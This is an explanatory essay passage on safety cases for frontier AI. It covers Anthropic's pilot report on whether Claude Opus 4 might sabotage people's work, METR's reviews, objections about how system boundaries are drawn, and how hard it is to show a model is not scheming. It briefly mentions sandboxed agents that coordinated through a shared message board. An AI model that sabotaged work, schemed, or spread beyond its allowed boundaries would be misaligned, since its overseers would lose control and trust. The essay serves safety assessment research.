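Anthropic had already found that it couldn't rely on inability alone. In 2025 it spent six months gathering information from hundreds of people and writing a pilot report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 might sabotage people's work. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (2025), Anthropic researcher Samuel Bowman calls the report the first safety case by a leading developer about the classic risk of misalignment. He says that without monitoring, current models can already "do a lot of quite scary things". DeepMind's kind of argument wouldn't work for such a model, so its developer has to show that the model is unlikely to use these abilities or that somebody would stop it.

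The 60-page report describes nine pathways to catastrophe. Anthropic chose them as representative rather than exhaustive, so its conclusion depends on how well they stand in for pathways the report doesn't describe. If the same monitoring would catch sabotage by all nine pathways, it may well catch sabotage by a tenth. But omitting a pathway that avoids the monitoring altogether would be as serious as omitting a fourth threat from DeepMind's case. Bowman also reports that working with a real deployment exposed constraints that hypothetical exercises had missed.

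METR reviewed that pilot report in October 2025 and Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. DeepMind's reviewers describe METR's work as the closest to their own. They say they had only limited contact with DeepMind and had to reconstruct its system and the system's possible failures themselves. With closer contact, they say, they could have sent the case back early and asked for the missing information.

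### Austin Long's objection

Closer contact wouldn't help if the developer doesn't have the missing information either. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, argues that applying the method to highly capable AI immediately raises unsolved scientific problems in agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents are and how they pursue goals. Long makes this criticism from within safety engineering, as a doctoral student at the University of York.

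Safety engineers begin by drawing a boundary between the system and its environment. Long writes that if they draw it too narrowly, they leave out risks they are responsible for, and if too widely, they have to answer for things they can't control. For a drug pump, they can draw it around the pump, its software and its valve. But an agent that can write files, send messages and run code keeps changing what it is connected to. OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face incident started out in separate sandboxes, but became more like one system when they began to use a shared message board. A safety case for a single agent in a single sandbox wouldn't have covered what they did together.

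Defining harm is difficult too. The thresholds of $1 billion or 100 deaths work for an event like the CrowdStrike outage. But the reviewers' definition excludes small losses that an assistant causes to each of a billion people, however large the total, because they don't come from a single incident. Money and deaths are also poor measures of a gradual loss of human control over AI.

One reply is that safety engineers already know how to draw wide boundaries. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) draws one that includes the developers who instruct an agent, the software that checks its output, the monitoring and the company's policies. DeepMind's reviewers drew such a boundary from public information alone.

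But the reviewers also wanted the description to cover where the model's goals come from, how they change and where its planning happens. They thought a developer could describe these without fully explaining what goes on inside the model. Nobody can yet describe them reliably for a large language model, so Long's objection is hard to answer here. An engineer can include goals in the description, but a certifier cannot check that part without a theory of how a model acquires them.

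The objection matters much less for a system that can't change its own limits. The hospital decides what the model in the appointment system can read and send, whatever the model's goals, and enforces those limits with ordinary software. Developers of general-purpose agents give up much of that advantage as they add tools and permissions.

### Imperfect safety cases and biased authors

A developer may also be unable to write a convincing safety case for a model that is safe. *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* notes that it might be much easier to make a model 80% likely to be safe than to have an 80% chance of being highly confident that it is safe. Suppose 100 companies each have a model that looks the same in every available test, and 80 of the models aren't scheming. Each company can honestly claim an 80% chance that its model isn't scheming, but none can claim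 99%, because it can't tell whether its model is one of the other 20. A regulator who required 99% would have to refuse all 100 models, including the 80 that aren't scheming.

That might be the right decision if a scheming model could kill millions of people. For smaller dangers, an imperfect safety case can be worth having because it shows people where to disagree. If DeepMind had published only its test scores and a statement that the model was safe, the reviewers couldn't have discovered that DeepMind was relying on a doubtful comparison with human employees. They saw many of the problems on first reading, before their detailed analysis. DeepMind could fix some of these by narrowing its top claim or defining its terms.

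Writing a safety case can also help its authors think more clearly. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* quotes the researcher Joshua Clymer, who expects most of the benefit to come from this. He says that working on safety cases drew his attention to faults too rare to show up in tests but common enough to occur in use. A developer who publishes only test scores may never have to consider what the tests would miss.

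However, people building an argument for safety tend to notice the evidence that supports it, and a company that wants to release its model has a financial reason to give in to this confirmation bias. DeepMind listed many defeaters of its own safety case, including that AI agents may act too fast for human oversight and that it had compared its models with very few people. It said that these were important but that the case would hold for the near future. The reviewers objected that DeepMind neither estimated the risks nor explained why they were acceptable.

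The reviewers tried to counter this bias by setting out to show that the system wasn't safe to deploy. They also had each person write down doubts before the group discussed them, so that nobody would simply follow the others. But people who look for faults in a long argument will nearly always find some, so finding faults is only weak evidence about whether a system is safe. A certifier has to consider how each fault would affect the argument. Refuting the claim about human oversight removes a step the whole argument needs, whereas an undefined term may only need a definition. To find out how often reviewers miss serious faults, a certifier could plant some in a safety case and count how many the reviewers find, as auditors do with models.

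A safety case is also less informative if nobody has to think hard to produce it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, warn that AI tools can now generate convincing documents and that developers are under pressure to work fast, so a well-written case may no longer show that anyone at the company understands the system. They propose requiring whoever approves a deployment to explain the argument, predict the system's behaviour, challenge the reasoning, revise it when the facts change, and record what they don't understand. They worked out tests of this understanding for a fictional robot manufacturer that uses an AI coding agent, but haven't yet tried them on a real decision-maker.
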